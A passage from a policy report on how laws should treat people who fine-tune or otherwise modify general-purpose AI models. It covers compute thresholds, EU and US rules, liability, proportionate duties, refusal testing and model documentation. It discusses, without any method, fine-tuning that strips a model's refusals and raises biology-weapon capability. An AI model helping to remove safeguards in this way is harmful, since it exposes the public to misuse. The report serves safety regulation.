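One alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. The Commission's research service published a study by outside experts, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They suggest comparing the original and modified models either by their capabilities in different areas or by their answers to the same individual questions. Because this takes extensive testing, they also consider simpler proxies, such as the compute or data used in fine-tuning, but want experiments to establish how well each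 predicts a change in behaviour. They know of no technique that can put an upper bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

Measuring behaviour would be fairer to a modifier who rewrites the software to run faster without altering the answers, but it would still require a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and they leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

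The choice of questions would matter as much as the threshold. If only 100 of a test's 10,000 questions were dangerous requests, the model in Case B could answer every dangerous request that the original refused and still agree with the original on 99% of the questions. A regulator would have to score refusals and hazardous knowledge separately to detect either Case B or Case C.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They borrow an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. Some failures have little to do with the amount of compute used. In one of their examples, a chatbot gives harmful advice to a suicidal user because the people who fine-tuned it left out psychological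 warning signs.

Which modifiers the hybrid would cover depends on how its two parts are combined. If a modifier had to both exceed the compute threshold and increase risk, Cases B and C would still not be covered. If an increase in risk were enough, every modifier would need to do some scanning, and the hospital might not think to scan for lost refusals.

### American bills on derivatives

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, also used compute to determine when a modifier became a developer, but it left no gap in responsibility below the threshold. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became a developer if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

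California's threshold for modifiers was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the EU's one third if the original model was trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. For larger models, the California threshold is stricter because it is a smaller share of the original compute. If the original model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier would have become a developer in California at 15% of that compute.

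A version fine-tuned with less than that was a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from creating an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It therefore remained responsible for a modified version unless the modification was large enough to transfer responsibility to the modifier. Under the EU's rule, by contrast, a modification below the threshold doesn't make anyone the provider of a new model. The original provider's duties continue, but they concern the model it developed.

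SB 1047 would have dealt with a change like Case B by making the original developer prepare for it. Defenders of open models objected to this. The bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee, but developers would have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The three cases illustrate his point. The original model used about a sixteenth of the compute needed for the bill to cover it, so the bill would not have covered any modification of it either.

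California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, drops the idea of a covered derivative and mostly requires large developers to be open about their safety practices. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. On the most natural reading, the original developer's compute doesn't count towards the modifier's total, so a modifier doesn't become a frontier developer by adding a little training to a model already over the threshold, and hardly any modifiers are covered.

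SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The requirement covers a developer's own updates but not small companies that change someone else's model.

In June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes, New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That version would have applied to well-funded companies that copy a leading model's abilities, which a rule based only on the new model's training compute could miss.

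Two US Senate bills from September 2025 use substantial modification, rather than a compute threshold, as the test for when a modifier is treated as a developer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system. The AI LEAD Act would let an injured person sue a company that uses an AI product as if the company were the developer, if it had substantially modified the product. Neither bill is law. This wording could cover a dangerous change to a model within the bills' scope even if the change took too little compute to meet a threshold. But modifiers might not know whether they were covered until a regulator or court decided.

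### Substantial modification in product law

The EU already uses the phrase "substantial modification" in two laws about products, and in neither does it depend on compute.

The AI Act applies the concept of substantial modification to high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its initial assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a modification takes over as the system's provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that this definition doesn't carry over to general-purpose models because they have no single intended purpose to change.

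The law could still apply to a product built from a modified model. If the hospital's summariser began to recommend treatments, for example, it might become a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. In June 2026 the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation.

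The other law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

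Where product-safety rules already define a substantial modification, the directive adopts their definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the level of risk.

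This test can cover a small change with serious effects. Suppose the company in Case C sells its model to laboratories, and a technician is injured by following a wrong instruction from the model. The company could be liable as a manufacturer even though it used only 1% of the original compute. It would have a defence if the fault lay in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect.

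The hospital might count as a manufacturer if a summary left out an allergy and a patient came to harm, although the parties could dispute whether it had put the model into service commercially. The uploader in Case B probably would not, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under both laws, an original developer that considers clinical fine-tuning in its risk assessment may make the hospital's change less likely to count as substantial, which could leave the developer with more of the liability. That would discourage developers from anticipating modifications, contrary to the aim of a duty to do so. A narrow reading would reduce the problem by treating a change as "foreseen" only if the developer had assessed the modified product and arranged for it to remain safe. Merely listing fine-tuning as a possibility would not count.

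Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. A modifier would then need only one assessment to know its position under both. This could work with their hybrid test, but under the one-third rule hardly any modifier would be a manufacturer, and an injured person might have to sue an original developer who could show that the defect appeared later.

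There is also a good reason for the tests to differ. A court deciding a liability claim can examine what caused an injury that has already happened. Someone who has to register or evaluate a model needs to know beforehand that the duty applies, so a regulatory test has to be more predictable, even if it is cruder.

### Williams and colleagues' alternative

Williams and colleagues suggest four standards for any criterion used to decide which modifiers to regulate. It should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game, and narrow enough to exclude modifiers who pose little danger. The table compares five possible criteria against these standards, based partly on the strengths and weaknesses that Williams and colleagues list.

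| Criterion | Good proxy for risk? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Not too broad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third of the original compute | Poor; misses all three cases if the modifier knows the original figure | Yes, if the original developer discloses enough | No; a modifier can stop just short | Covers almost nobody |
| Any fine-tuning | Weak; ignores what changed | Yes | Partly; other methods would escape | Far too broad |
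| Fine-tuning on hazardous data | Good for some risks | Hard to separate from ordinary biology | Partly; a modifier could relabel its data | Depends on the definition |
| A marked gain in capability | Good for some risks | Only by testing the finished model | Partly; a modifier could choose easy tests | Fairly narrow if limited to dangerous fields |
| Knowingly altered safeguards | Good if the original model is dangerous without them | The change is easy to test, but the knowledge is hard to prove | Partly; a modifier could claim ignorance | Fairly narrow |

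No criterion does well on all four, so Williams and colleagues combine several. Under their test, a modifier is exempt if the original model isn't subject to regulation, because the aim is to stop modifiers from undermining existing rules rather than to extend those rules to more models. When the original model is regulated, the test covers any modifier that intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way. Regulators could still exempt the modifier if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

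A modifier that left the safeguards alone is covered only if it has some other reason to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk. Regulators could list signs of this:

- The original developer has explicitly warned about that kind of modification.
- The modified model is significantly more capable at tasks used in high-risk fields.
- The modification used a lot of compute.

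For the last of these, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high figure, perhaps 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. If that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure for modifiers would be 10²⁴ FLOP.

If that were the threshold, none of the three cases would get past the opening question, because the original model used only 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a weakness of the threshold because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, even a less advanced model could pose unacceptable risks if someone improved it enough. Suppose instead that the law did cover the original model.

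The uploader in Case B would be covered immediately for knowingly removing the safeguards, regardless of how much compute they used. That would let a regulator act against the uploader directly, if it could identify them. The biology company in Case C would also be covered, because its model is much better at tasks in a high-risk field. The company used only about one-sixteenth of the compute that counts as a warning sign, so without the capability criterion it would not be covered here either.

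The hospital in Case A would probably be exempt because it weakened the safeguards without knowing it and had no other reason to expect an unacceptable risk. The exemption seems right for a summariser that only hospital staff can use, but it depends on the hospital not knowing about the damage. If the team ran a refusal test, discovered the damage and kept using the model, it could then count as having knowingly altered the safeguards, while a team that never ran the test would have nothing to report.

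A regulator could reduce this incentive by also covering modifiers who should have known, for instance because the original developer told them in its documentation to repeat the refusal tests. It could also exempt those who found a loss and repaired it. But the first change would extend the rules to many more people, since nearly everyone who fine-tunes a well-documented model would have received that instruction.

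Williams and colleagues accept that their test requires modifiers to make difficult judgements about risk, and that some may be unable to calculate their compute accurately. They suggest the amount of fine-tuning data as a possible substitute for compute. A small team could measure this more easily, but like compute, it can miss risky changes, because a few hundred examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

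## Proportionate duties for small modifiers

A law that correctly identified the risky modifiers would still have to give them duties they could perform. The company in Case C has ten employees. Its obvious duty would be to run a new dangerous-capability evaluation of its biology model, but much larger organisations find these evaluations difficult.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation takes

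*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* distinguishes three main methods. Automated tests put a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model, so they are easy to repeat but can't reproduce the back-and-forth of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help. Human uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The results of red-teaming and human trials depend heavily on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks.

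The largest public trial in a biology laboratory shows how much work this can involve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost at $1.9 million and says that four people worked on the trial for more than a year. That is about 17 times what the biology company spent on computing for its training run, and four people would be nearly half the company's workforce. METR considers the need for skilled people a bigger obstacle than money.

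Automated tests are also expensive to create. METR estimates that one well-known set of virology questions cost $0.4 million and a broader biology benchmark cost $2.9 million. Running an existing test costs far less, but the company may not be able to get the private tests it most needs.

It would also need people to grade the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which non-experts planned hypothetical attacks with or without a model. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers screened out people who knew too little or too much. One panel of specialists then graded the science in each plan, and another graded practical matters such as the chance that security forces would stop the attacker. The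 biology company might have staff who could judge the science, but probably nobody who could judge the practical matters.

As a rough minimum for such work, the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests evaluators with a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or a similar qualification, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The answer may still depend on the kind of test. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is not a significant difference. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with models did better than both novices with only the internet and experts. A company that could afford only one study might therefore reach either conclusion. The laboratory trial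 also used models from mid-2025, and METR warns that it may have understated what those models could do, since many participants were slow to learn how to use them.

### Four kinds of proportion

A proportionate duty is scaled to the change made, the risk it creates, or the means and control of the party that bears it. Lawmakers who promise proportionate rules often don't specify which they mean, and the choice matters a lot in the three cases. The costs in the table use the same processor prices as before.

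| | Size of the change | Risk it could create | Modifier's means | Modifier's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: hospital | About $75 of computing | Small, because only staff use the model | Three people, with a hospital behind them | The weights and every use |
| Case B: uploader | Less than $1 | As large as the original model's knowledge allows | One person | Complete before the upload, none over copies afterwards |
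| Case C: biology company | About $110,000 | Possibly severe | Ten people | The weights and every use, unless it publishes them |

The conflict is clearest in Case B. The uploader would have almost no duties if duties depended on the size of the change or the modifier's means, but would have the heaviest duties of the three if they depended on risk and the original model contained enough knowledge to help with a severe attack.

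Williams and colleagues think duties should presumably be proportionate to the modification. They list the modifier's revenue and number of employees as possible criteria for regulation, but note that size is a poor guide to risk. They also consider regulating only modifiers who control the weights. These modifiers may be better able to reduce the risk, but some people might see the rule as a penalty on open models.

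Each measure seems best suited to a different purpose. The risk should determine how safe the modified model has to be. The modifier's resources should affect how it shows that the model is safe enough and who pays for this, and how much control it has should determine which tasks it does itself. The size of the change is mainly useful for deciding when a regulator should look more closely.

### Relief for small firms

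The EU's code of practice divides things up in roughly this way. It scales the depth of a risk assessment to the risk, then gives smaller companies some relief:

- They may include less detail in their reports on a model, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.
- They may put one member of the supervisory board in charge of overseeing risk, instead of a committee.
- They may ask the European AI Office for help with outside evaluations and with monitoring a model after release.

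The code also allows exemptions from some reporting commitments. But none of this relief lets a small company release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, or skip the evaluation because the company is small. That is sensible, because a weapon built with a small company's model would do as much damage as one built with a large company's.

This relief is limited, though. Under the code, the AI Office "may provide support or resources", so a company can't count on getting them. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, and because of the one-third rule, few small modifiers will ever be among them. The company in Case C gets no relief under the code because it has no duties under the chapter.

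### Ought implies can

The main philosophical argument for lighter duties is that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. The company can't run a proper dangerous-capability evaluation, so on this view it has no duty to run one. A practical argument is that people who face an impossible requirement may only pretend to comply, as Cobbe and colleagues warned, and a sham evaluation could be worse than none if others rely on it.

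The usual reply is that whoever can't check a risk shouldn't create it. Someone who can't afford to repair their car's brakes has no duty to repair them, but still has to keep the car off the road. Similarly, the company may not be able to evaluate its model, but it can refrain from selling it. A rule against releasing the model until somebody has evaluated it would therefore never require the company to do something impossible.

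This reply is convincing when the modifier has reason to suspect serious harm. The biology company chose a field with known dangers, and its rising test scores show that the training worked. It also chose to spend its money on training and none on testing.

But the reply would block too many projects if it applied to everyone. Any fine-tuning might have some unexpected effect, so the hospital would have to give up its summariser, and so would anyone else who can't rule out every danger have to give up their project. Only companies with their own evaluation departments could then modify models. Most of the lost projects would have been harmless, and some, such as better security tools, would have reduced risk.

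Which duties a modifier can perform also depends on what others provide. The hospital can't write a good refusal test, but it can run one that the original developer supplies. Before imposing a duty on small modifiers, a government should therefore make sure that they can perform it. Williams and colleagues similarly note that modifiers can't update documentation unless the original developer is required to give them access to it.

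### What a law could ask of modifiers

Williams and colleagues list six types of obligation that a law could place on modifiers. A small team could do most of the work for four of them in a few hours or days: registering with an authority, updating the original model's documentation, reporting incidents to the original developer, and writing internal policies, for example on copyright. Adding safeguards to replace damaged ones takes more skill, and the repair may be incomplete. A small team is most likely to fail at the sixth obligation, testing and evaluation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a safety case for the modified model, which would be far beyond the hospital team's abilities.

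They would not impose all six on everyone. Under their sketch of a law, the modifiers it covers have two main duties. Modifiers must register, giving details of the model, the modification and the intended use. They must also show either that the modification does not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that they have reduced the risk, which they could do by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. Confining the model suits small teams well, because limiting who can use a model takes much less expertise than measuring what it can do.

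Relying on the original developer's work has precedents in medicine and aviation. The maker of a generic drug usually doesn't repeat the original's clinical trials. Williams and colleagues explain that it must instead show that its version is equivalent, which in the United States includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. A modifier could likewise show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

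The comparison is imperfect because a generic drug is supposed to be the same as the original, whereas people modify a model to make it different. The hospital wants better summaries, so it would have to show equivalence only on safety, such as in refusals and dangerous knowledge. Even that is hard, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model's behaviour affects safety.

In aviation, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to an existing type of aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the whole altered aircraft. An equivalent certificate for modified models would have caught the hospital's mistake of checking only the summaries.

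The lighter treatment of minor changes would be attractive for AI too, but it would be harder to apply. Engineers can often tell from the design of a part whether it will affect an aircraft's weight or strength, but modifiers can't similarly tell from a fine-tuning plan whether a model will stop refusing harmful requests. They would often have to run a quick test to find out whether their change was minor.

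These comparisons also assume that a regulator has approved the original product. Most models have no such approval, so a modifier who shows that its version is as safe as the original may not have shown that it is safe.

### Six lighter tasks

There are at least six ways to give a small modifier something more manageable than a full evaluation.

| Task | What it would catch | What it would miss |
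|---|---|---|
| Update the documentation for what changed | Risks the modifier already knows about | Side effects nobody looked for |
| Show that the model stays within the original safety case | Changes outside the conditions the original developer assumed | Mistakes in the original safety case |
| Compare the original and modified models on supplied tests | Large losses of refusals; clear gains in capability | Rare failures, and abilities that take long or costly tests to reveal |
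| Have a host, outside evaluator or government institute test the model | Dangers that need expert knowledge or private questions | Models that nobody submits |
| Register | Who is making risky changes, and to which models | Whether any particular model is safe |
| Avoid listed kinds of training data | Deliberate training in the most dangerous subjects | Lost refusals; dangerous skills learned from permitted data |

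Documentation and registration are the least burdensome duties, but they depend on what the modifier already knows. The hospital could accurately record that it had fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of clinical text without anyone learning that the refusals had weakened, and the uploader in Case B would not register at all.

A list of forbidden training data would be easy to follow if it named particular datasets, but harder to follow if it named subjects. Williams and colleagues give the example of a ban on fine-tuning with data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but they doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between dangerous biology and biology in general. A keyword list like the one O'Brien and colleagues used would presumably flag much of the biology company's data, and an expert would then have to sort through it.

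### Staying within the original safety case

Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could meet a general duty to assess risk by ensuring that its model stays within the bounds of the original developer's safety case. How much work this saves the modifier depends on how the original developer wrote the safety case.

Suppose the safety case doesn't rely on refusals and states the limits suggested earlier for Case C, which cover public biology data but not specialised laboratory records. The hospital could see within minutes that its project falls well inside those limits, while the biology company would know it needed a new evaluation.

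If the safety case had instead relied on the model's refusals, almost any fine-tuning could undermine it, and both teams would have to test. The approach also fails if the original developer publishes no safety case, or only a summary that leaves out the conditions. Developers may be reluctant to state conditions that reveal where their models are weakest.

### A cheap comparison

A refusal test supplied by the original developer doesn't need to be large. If a modified model gives harmful answers to a fraction q of dangerous requests, the chance that n randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer at all is

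(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 16%, about what Qi and colleagues found for one of their fine-tuned models, a test of 20 requests would miss the problem 3% of the time. If q is 1%, 20 requests would miss it 82% of the time, but 330 would miss it only about 4% of the time. Running 330 requests through both versions of the 70-billion-parameter model would probably cost less than $10 in computing, and another model could grade the answers. The formula assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will make, and it does not account for bad behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

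Cheap tests are less reliable for measuring capabilities. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers can shorten ordinary question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests in which a model works through long tasks with tools, the reduction is only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Running nine models through nine such tests cost about $40,000, and repeating each run eight times for reliability would cost about $320,000. A shortened test that ranks models correctly may also omit the few questions that matter for safety.

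A cheap test can understate or overstate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found that limiting how much computing a model may use on a task can make it look less capable than it is. NIST warns that an easy benchmark can suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests don't confirm. A modifier should therefore treat a large gain on a cheap test as a reason to get a better test, and the lack of a gain as only moderately reassuring.

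The European code includes a version of this comparison for models with systemic risk. A developer may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through a full assessment or was on the market before the code. The developer must foresee no materially different way for its model to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known differences, for example in safeguards, that would materially increase risk. The developer can then skip some requirements, including outside evaluation.

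If regulators extended this approach to small modifications, it would be a useful way to sort them. The biology company would fail at once because its model's scores had risen. The hospital might pass when it shouldn't, because its model's loss of refusals isn't a "known" difference until someone checks for it. A version for modifiers would have to explicitly require a refusal test.

### Getting someone else to test

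A host could run the refusal test on every model that people upload. At $10 per test, this would cost about $2,000 a day for new Qwen derivatives, which a large host could probably afford. The test would catch models like the one in Case B even if the uploader gave them innocent names, and the host could then label them or restrict access. It would not cover private models such as the hospital's.

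Hosts couldn't do the same for dangerous capabilities, because the expensive evaluations take experts and time. An outside evaluator could take on the few models that seem to need them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. It describes three levels of access, the highest of which combines full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. The biology company could easily give an evaluator the weights, but the original developer would have to supply comprehensive information about how it trained the model.

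Government institutes have an advantage when the test material is secret because they can work with security agencies and classified information. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that AI safety institutes coordinate shared infrastructure so that human uplift studies become routine and standardised. METR similarly suggests that institutes run large trials or that AI companies pay for them jointly. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple once the participants are in place.

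METR would like such trials to take place about twice a year, with quicker tests for individual models in between. It stresses that this approach works only if developers can reverse their release decisions, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model they still control. A modifier that has already published its weights can do little about a worrying result that arrives five months later. Small companies that want to rely on shared trials should therefore keep their weights private until the results are in.

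### A package for the hospital

In Case A, a proportionate set of duties could look like this:

1. Start from a model whose developer supplies a refusal test and a pass mark.
2. Run the test on the original and fine-tuned versions, and include some requests that look like patient notes.
3. If the fine-tuned version fails, add safety examples to its training and test it again, or add a filter that blocks dangerous requests.
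4. Keep the model inside the hospital, and use it only for summaries.
5. Add a short account of the training and the test results to the model's documentation.

This might take the team two or three days, and the computing would cost less than the original training run. The hospital doesn't need to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, because clinical notes are unlikely to have taught the model much about weapons, and few people can use it. Requiring the hospital to register would also be excessive, since a regulator would learn little from thousands of similar entries. The hospital should still check the summaries for medical errors, which are more likely to hurt someone than anything in the refusal test.

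The package depends on the hospital keeping the model's weights private. If the hospital published them for other hospitals to use, it could no longer rely on restricted access or its own filters, and the model itself would have to pass the refusal test before release.

### A package for the biology company

The company in Case C should have more to do, even though it isn't much bigger than the hospital team:

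1. Register before training, stating which model it will modify, what kind of data it will use and who its customers will be.
2. Compare its plans with the conditions in the original safety case.
3. Keep the weights on its own servers, and sell access only to laboratories whose identity and purpose it has checked.
4. Run the refusal test and ordinary biology benchmarks on both versions.
5. If biology scores rise markedly, give a copy to an outside evaluator or government institute that holds private tests, and don't publish the weights unless the result is acceptable.

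In the earlier example, the company's model scored 63 on a private biology test for which the highest acceptable score was 60. The company would learn this in time to act. It could keep selling access to laboratories if its filters and customer checks reduced the risk enough, but it couldn't publish the weights. If it thought the result was a false alarm, it could enter the model in the next shared trial.

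The company can afford most of this package, but perhaps not the outside evaluation. It seems fair that the company should pay the extra cost of testing its own model, while governments or large AI companies pay to create the tests and train the experts. Otherwise only large companies could afford to improve models in useful but dangerous fields. Public money might end up subsidising private products, but developing one good biology test for everyone is probably cheaper than having each company develop its own, which would be worse.

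There may also be no evaluator available. The European code lets a developer proceed without an outside evaluation if it searched early, found nobody qualified, and accounts for the added uncertainty when judging the risk. For the biology company, that should mean continuing to sell restricted access and not publishing the weights.

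## Documentation, licences and records of a model's descent

Both packages depend on the modifier having received information from the original developer. The hospital in Case A needs a refusal test and a pass mark, and the biology company in Case C needs the conditions of the original safety case. A regulator investigating an incident would also need to know which model a derivative came from. This information can be passed on in a model's documentation, in the licence that sets out what people may do with it, and in a record of its descent, which names each earlier model back to the original.

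### Model cards

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file with machine-readable fields at the top and free text below. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* advises uploaders to cover the model's intended uses and limitations, how they trained it, which datasets they used and how it scored on evaluations. The advice doesn't mention safeguards, so the hospital could follow all of it and report evaluation scores only for summarising notes.

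Many uploaders provide much less. Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a card. The median card was about 240 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters. Nearly all the models in family trees had a card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically.

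A short card can be adequate when someone has only compressed a model, since they may have little to add beyond a link to the original. But the automatic wording appeared only on fine-tuned models and adapters, whose makers have the most to report. Laufer and colleagues suspect it comes from training software. If so, the makers of that software could improve thousands of cards by having it insert the parent's exact name and a blank entry for refusal-test results before and after training. The hospital team would then learn about the test without reading any research.

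### What European law requires developers to pass on

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the first set covers training, testing and evaluation results, and authorities can request it. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, and must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

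*Annex XII*, on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's reference site for the Act, lists the minimum contents of this second set. The list leaves out much of what a modifier needs.

| Information | In the minimum for companies building on the model? |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, licence and acceptable-use policy | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes |
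| Training compute, or number of training tokens | No |
| Results of safety tests | No, though authorities can request evaluation results |
| Effect of fine-tuning on the safeguards | Not by name, though it could count as a limitation |
| A refusal test to repeat | No |

The missing compute figure matters in Case C, because whether the company becomes a provider under the one-third rule may depend on it.

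The Act also defines the recipients as providers of AI systems. The hospital would probably qualify, since it puts its own summariser into service. Someone who only publishes modified weights fits this definition less well, although their mistakes could spread much further.

A larger gap comes from an exemption for open-source models. Developers do not have to produce either set of documents for a model under a free and open-source licence if they publish its weights and information on its architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. The original model in the three cases would probably be exempt if its licence qualified, but its developer would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

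The exemption for free and open-source models frees developers from the duty to inform modifiers in the cases where modifiers most need it, because people who download weights may have nobody to ask. One defence of the exemption is that developers of open models already publish a lot and some are volunteers. A licence that forbids certain uses might not count as free and open-source, in which case a developer that adds such terms would also take on the documentation duties.

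Companies that sign the EU's code of practice make more specific commitments, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. They agree to publish a contact address, keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after release, and normally answer requests for necessary further information within 14 days. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the chapter says developers should give companies building on the model the information intended for them without waiting for a request. Developers may still protect trade secrets. A modifier that becomes a provider documents only the modification, so its customers also need the original developer's documents.

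The right to ask questions would help the biology company, which could ask whether the original evaluation took into account training on specialised laboratory records. But the chapter repeats the exemption for open models. Documentation for older models may also be slow to arrive, since developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

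### Licences that restrict use

Responsible AI licences (RAIL) forbid particular harmful uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) finds similar restrictions on defamation and harassment in the licences of the BigScience research collaboration, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Gemma licence also requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the terms, so in principle the restrictions apply even to people who have never dealt with Google.

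Licences can be hard to enforce. Srikumar and colleagues point out that typically only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that the terms may conflict or be open to interpretation. A person harmed by a derivative would therefore usually have to rely on the original developer, who may see little point in suing an individual over a model that earns the developer nothing. Enforcement through model hosts is cheaper than a lawsuit. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that a host could list the licences whose terms are clear enough to act on, and handle requests to take down models that breach them.

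Defenders of open source object to use restrictions on principle, because open-source licences by convention let people use software for any purpose. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that, in practice, restrictions could drive users to less restricted models and so reduce investment in the safest ones. But a developer that permits every use has no legal ground to object to any of them.

The objection has less force against conditions about information. A licence could permit every use and still require modifiers to name the parent model and pass on its documentation. This would extend current practice only modestly, since many permissive licences already require people to credit the original author. It would also be more useful to the hospital than a ban on harassment, because the hospital never intended to harass anyone.

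### Whether the terms survive

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent model and a derivative, and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. They then put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of these changes, and 84% of changes went from a licence earlier in that order to a later one. Seven of the first eight licences were commercial or otherwise restrictive, including those for Gemma and Llama, while none of the last eight were commercial. When Gemma's licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

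The 15% figure probably understates how often restrictions disappear, because most models with a stated licence have a permissive one, with few restrictions to lose. The study also covers only derivatives whose makers named a parent model, and people who ignore a licence may be less likely to name the parent.

A second study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), followed licences from models into finished software. It identified 136,375 GitHub projects whose code runs one of about 7,000 popular models. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's, mostly because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Among projects using models with specialised machine-learning licences, only 0.4% kept that type of licence.

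Those figures depend on a strict reading, in which a program that uses such a model must carry the model's terms. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a general compatibility table from the EU, the rate of conflict fell to 3.2%. Many of the programs presumably fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, so their users could still find the original licence there. Still, a compatible licence was available for 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that most of these developers could have complied while using the same model, and were careless or unaware of the terms.

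### Declared and inferred parents

Hugging Face records a model's descent in the "base_model" field of its model card. The uploader enters the parent's name, or several names for a merge. The site then displays the link and lets visitors search for other derivatives of the same parent. It can determine whether the derivative is a merge, an adapter or a compressed copy, but it relies on the uploader to identify the parent.

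The base_model field is optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models had no parent listed. Some of these were presumably original models with no parent, and the uploaders of others may have forgotten to fill in the field. In *Add base_model metadata*, a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed filling it in for one model, and the uploader thanked them and accepted the change. Even a completed field may not help, since *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes entries that gave only a generic name or a folder on somebody's computer.

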